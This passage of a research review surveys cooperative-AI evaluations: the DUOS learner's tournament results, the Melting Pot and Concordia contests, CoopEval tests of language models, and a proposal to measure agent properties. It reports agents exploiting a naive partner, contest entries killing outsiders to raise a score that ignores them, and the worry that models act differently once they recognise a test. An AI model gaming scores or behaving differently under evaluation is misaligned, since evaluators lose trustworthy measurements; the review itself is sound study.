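| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

DUOS came first with an average of 2.18, although it earned less than its partner in six of the eight pairings. M-FOS outscored all eight of its partners but came fourth, with 1.91. When M-FOS beat M-FOS-H by 1.05 to 1.04, for example, it earned less than half of what DUOS earned when it lost to LOLA.

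DUOS's games with the naive learner contributed most to its score. If every agent's games with the naive learner were excluded, DUOS would still rank first, but its lead over second-placed LOLA would shrink from 0.22 to 0.10.

At the start, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent and DUOS in 16.4 percent. The naive learner's average payoff of 0.90 is below its security level of 1. To find out how DUOS kept its partner cooperating, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1 percent of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37 per round in the last match instead of 4.39. DUOS had therefore relied on changing its policy as its partner learned.

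DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4 percent of rounds over the 50 matches and in 99.8 percent by the end. Copies from separate training runs did about as well. Whether DUOS looks like a cooperator or an exploiter therefore depends on whether it is seen playing these copies or the naive learner.

### When winning costs points

In Stag Hunt, DUOS outscored all six of its partners but came fifth, with an average of 3.42, while M-FOS came first with 3.67. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each. A player can get ahead only by hunting hare while its partner hunts stag, which gives it 3 and its partner 0. In every round where DUOS got ahead, it therefore scored one point less than it would have if both had hunted stag.

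DUOS played Stag Hunt with the update rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a smaller field without SHAPER, using a rule trained on Stag Hunt raised DUOS's average score from 3.42 to 3.67 and its rank from fourth to second. But its lead over M-FOS when the two played each other fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

Average payoff and rank can also point in opposite directions. In the version of Chicken used here, two players who swerve get 3 each, two who drive straight get nothing, and if only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Lee and colleagues entered two versions of DUOS separately in a tournament with the same five rivals:

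| Result in Chicken | Trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 1.810 | 2.105 |
| Rank among six entrants | 1 | 3 |
| Payoff against M-FOS | 0.108 | 0.979 |
| Exploitability | 0.020 | 0.885 |

*Exploitability* is the payoff a new learner earns against DUOS when trained to exploit it, minus the payoff tit-for-tat earns against DUOS. The version trained on Chicken learned to yield to M-FOS, which raised its own payoff but also raised M-FOS's tournament average from 1.60 to 2.31. The other version mostly crashed into M-FOS, which lowered both agents' scores. The version trained on Chicken finished third, but a designer who wants the agent to earn points would choose it.

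The ranking also changed when SHAPER joined. DUOS, using the rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma, fell from first to third, while the naive learner rose from fourth to second. SHAPER almost always drives straight, so entrants that yielded to it scored about 1 per round, and those that didn't scored almost nothing.

In the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five and learned much like an ordinary selfish learner. But it had the highest average across all five games after the researchers rescaled the scores to give the best entrant in each game 1 and the worst 0. Only four methods played all five games, and each rescaled score depends on how the best and worst entrants did.

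### Exploiters and missing rivals

A good tournament score doesn't show how well an agent would do against a partner designed to beat it. To prepare DUOS for such partners, Lee and colleagues ran six more rounds of training. In each, they froze the update rule and trained an exploiter that could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then trained DUOS against a mixture that included these exploiters.

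This clearly helped in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game. Exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144, and DUOS went from outscoring three of its six opponents to outscoring all six. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078 and improved in just three of five training runs, which could easily be chance. DUOS's tournament score there barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.18. The method may have helped less in this game because it emphasised the exploiters that lowered DUOS's payoff the most. Those exploiters also gain the most in a zero-sum game, but not necessarily in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

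The tournaments also left out some important rivals. Before admitting a method, the researchers tried to reproduce its published results. They excluded Advantage Alignment, which failed in all six attempts, and LOQA, a related method that succeeded in only one of six. They admitted SHAPER even though it fell slightly short in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These checks make the remaining comparisons more trustworthy, but they also changed which agents competed. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with Advantage Alignment behave much like tit-for-tat, which was also missing from the tournaments. It is unknown whether DUOS would still come first among more partners that reliably reward cooperation.

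### Partners the designers have never seen

Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent environments from Google DeepMind, tests agents with unfamiliar partners. In the procedure described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), designers train a group of agents, the *focal population*, in a known environment. The organisers then add a *background population*, whose members the focal agents have never met. In "resident" scenarios most players are focal agents, and in "visitor" scenarios most are background players.

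Extreme specialists are at a disadvantage because the designers don't know in advance how many of their agents will play. In Cleanup, an agent that only cleans would be of little use among copies of itself, because nobody would collect the apples. An agent that only collects might do well as a lone visitor among cleaners, but a group of such agents would soon run out of apples.

To build the background players, the organisers trained networks on special rewards and combined the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One of them cleans only when other players are cleaning. If a scenario has $m$ focal agents with total rewards $R_1,\dots,R_m$, the score is their average:

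$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i.$$

The background players' rewards don't appear in the formula. Suppose two focal agents and one background player share a territory worth 9 points. If all three divide it equally, the score is 3. If the focal agents drive the background player out and split the territory, the score is 4.5.

A 2023 contest tested agents in four environments: Cleanup, a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players, a harvesting game and a game about territory. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 new scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier method. Recordings of the territory game show two focal agents killing the only background player and then sharing the territory peacefully. More generally, high-scoring teams often left the background players with low rewards.

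The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each environment. The programs could tell focal agents from background players, so they could easily treat the two groups differently. The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit this difference and had not planned for hand-written ones. In a closer analysis of eight entries, the winner was the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It could still win because the ranking averaged scores across all the environments.

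Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Their score measured only how well agents achieved their own goals. They suggest also reporting how the background players fare, using several measures of welfare and ranking teams within each environment.

The Southampton team and these focal agents both gained by treating their own group differently from outsiders, but the two scoring systems reward different kinds of teamwork. Melting Pot averages the focal agents' rewards, so a focal agent's sacrifice raises the score only if other focal agents gain more than it loses. Taking rewards from the background players always raises the score.

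### From one score to several abilities

A single average doesn't show why an entry did well. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest to estimate each entry's abilities separately. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven labels, after removing duplicates and any label that was not associated with lower scores.

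Their statistical model gives each entry a *base chance* $\rho$ and an ability $\theta_j$ for each label $j$, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario, rescaled to the same range, is a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario has label } j,\\ \rho & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6 should score $0.95^7\approx0.70$ in a scenario with no labels and $0.95^6\times0.6\approx0.44$ in one that requires only reciprocity. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another.

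The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios that required none of the seven abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The researchers conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation helped little. This applied to some trained agents as well as the hand-written winner.

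The individual ability estimates are less reliable. The labels "teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to the same scenarios, so the data can't show whether an entry teaches its partners or merely punishes them. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, and the model doesn't account for differences between the four environments. It also infers abilities from the focal agents' rewards alone, so a group that scored well in a "reciprocity" scenario by driving out its partners would get credit for reciprocity. To rule this out, researchers would have to check the agents' behavior as well as their rewards.

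### Concordia and language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, applies the resident and visitor tests to language models. It reports a 2024 contest in which the agents talked, bargained and acted in text. In one of the five settings, workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but each worker earns more today by going to work. The other settings involve haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing short games on a reality show.

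Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The teams could change only the surrounding code, which managed the agent's memory and instructions. This kept teams with larger budgets from winning by using a better model.

Across 14 new scenarios, the average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline agent designed to act rationally. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, which a Prisoner's Dilemma without messages can't test. This difference is plausible in the strike setting, where an agent may understand that everyone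 would gain from a strike but fail because it can't convince enough others.

Part of the low average may have had little to do with cooperation, because agents got distracted from their goals and the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the scenarios they had practised on, which suggests overfitting. The results come from 25 teams using one small model from 2024, and a more capable model might do much better on some of these tasks.

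### Does cooperation belong to the agent or to the rules?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of the games rather than the agents. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which one player has to trust another to share the returns on an investment, and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund.

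When a game was played once with no additional rules, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round but see how each new partner has behaved recently. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
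- *Mediation*: players can let a mediator with a publicly known plan choose their moves.
- *Contracts*: players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If one player exploits the other, the exploiter gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets 2 if the other player also delegates, and can't be exploited if the other doesn't. Delegating scores at least as well as any other choice, whatever the other player does.

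A suitable contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. If a player who defects on a cooperator has to give that cooperator 1.5, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 1.5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (2 versus 1.5) and a defector (1.5 versus 1).

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model in a game proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winner. The next table gives average payoffs over all four games, rescaled so that 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common:

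| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No additional rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. Reputation worked worst, and more information about past partners made it worse still. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record.

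Changing the rules took the same six models from almost no cooperation to most of its benefits. But the models also differed under the same rules. With mediation, Gemini with reasoning scored 0.87 and GPT-4o only 0.24. A mechanism can make cooperation the best choice, but an agent still has to recognise this and act on it. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was its best choice, but then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. When the game was repeated, the scores were much closer, from 0.50 to 0.65.

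A high average payoff can also hide an unequal division. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. This is possible because players can pay each other. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. The gap narrowed after selection, when models that still defected were rarer.

Without the additional rules, selection removed the cooperators, as in earlier experiments with selfish learners. Adding repetition, mediation or contracts reversed this, and the models that failed to cooperate were removed instead. However, selection was limited to six existing models. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, a learner trained against a capable language model found ways to exploit it that the model had not been prepared for. Tewolde and colleagues did not train such exploiters, and they leave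 agents built for these games to future work.

The arrangements also differ in what they require. Contracts need someone to enforce payments, and mediation needs a third party that all the players trust. Repetition needs neither, which makes its result after selection especially interesting, but the players have to expect to meet again.

The models were told to pursue their own points, so these scores measure how well a model pursues a selfish goal when cooperation can serve it, not how willing it is to cooperate by default. A model that defects in the single-round game may simply be following its instructions.

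### Should researchers measure something else?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It gives four reasons:

- The games are too simple to generalise from, while in more complex ones it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
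- Language models react strongly to how a game is described, and they have probably read about the famous ones in training.
- Current models don't pursue goals very strategically, so what looks like cooperation may be incompetence.
- A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The Foundation proposes measuring the properties that produce cooperation or conflict, including altruism, spite, how much an agent values the future, whether it keeps commitments even to its own disadvantage, whether it can judge who is trustworthy, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions and separately measure how strongly a given agent has it. They could test one property in many tasks, some of which might be harder to recognise as tests.

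Some of the evidence supports this argument. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game's simplicity or its frequent appearance in training data may explain this. The Concordia agents struggled most with skills that the plain game never requires. But complexity alone doesn't solve the problem. The environments in the Melting Pot contest were far richer, and a hand-written program still won.

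The Foundation's point about strategic incompetence is based on work from 2024 and fits newer results less well. Most of the models in *CoopEval* defected when it was to their advantage and often cooperated when the rules made cooperation worthwhile, and they usually explained their choices in terms of self-interest. But GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen still showed some incompetence. They often defected in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the shared-fund game even when the games were repeated and they had the most to gain from a good start.

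Measuring properties is also difficult because a property may change with the partner or game. DUOS would look altruistic with its copies and ruthless with a naive learner. Its exploitability in Chicken was 0.020 or 0.885 depending on which game it had trained on, so the number describes a particular rule in a particular game. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group but not another, and that analyses could become obsolete if researchers define a key property badly. The Melting Pot labels that didn't separate teaching from punishment are an early example of poor definition.

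We also can't predict an outcome from an agent's properties without knowing the rules of the game. *CoopEval* tested the same six models throughout, and their average score ranged from 0.07 to 0.80 across conditions. The Foundation limits its proposal to agents but accepts that outside infrastructure matters too.

It also suggests that simulated dilemmas remain useful for testing predictions about agents whose properties researchers have already measured. Simple games suit this purpose because an experimenter can change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues learned more about DUOS by freezing its final policy than from its rank, and they could do so easily because that policy consists of five probabilities.
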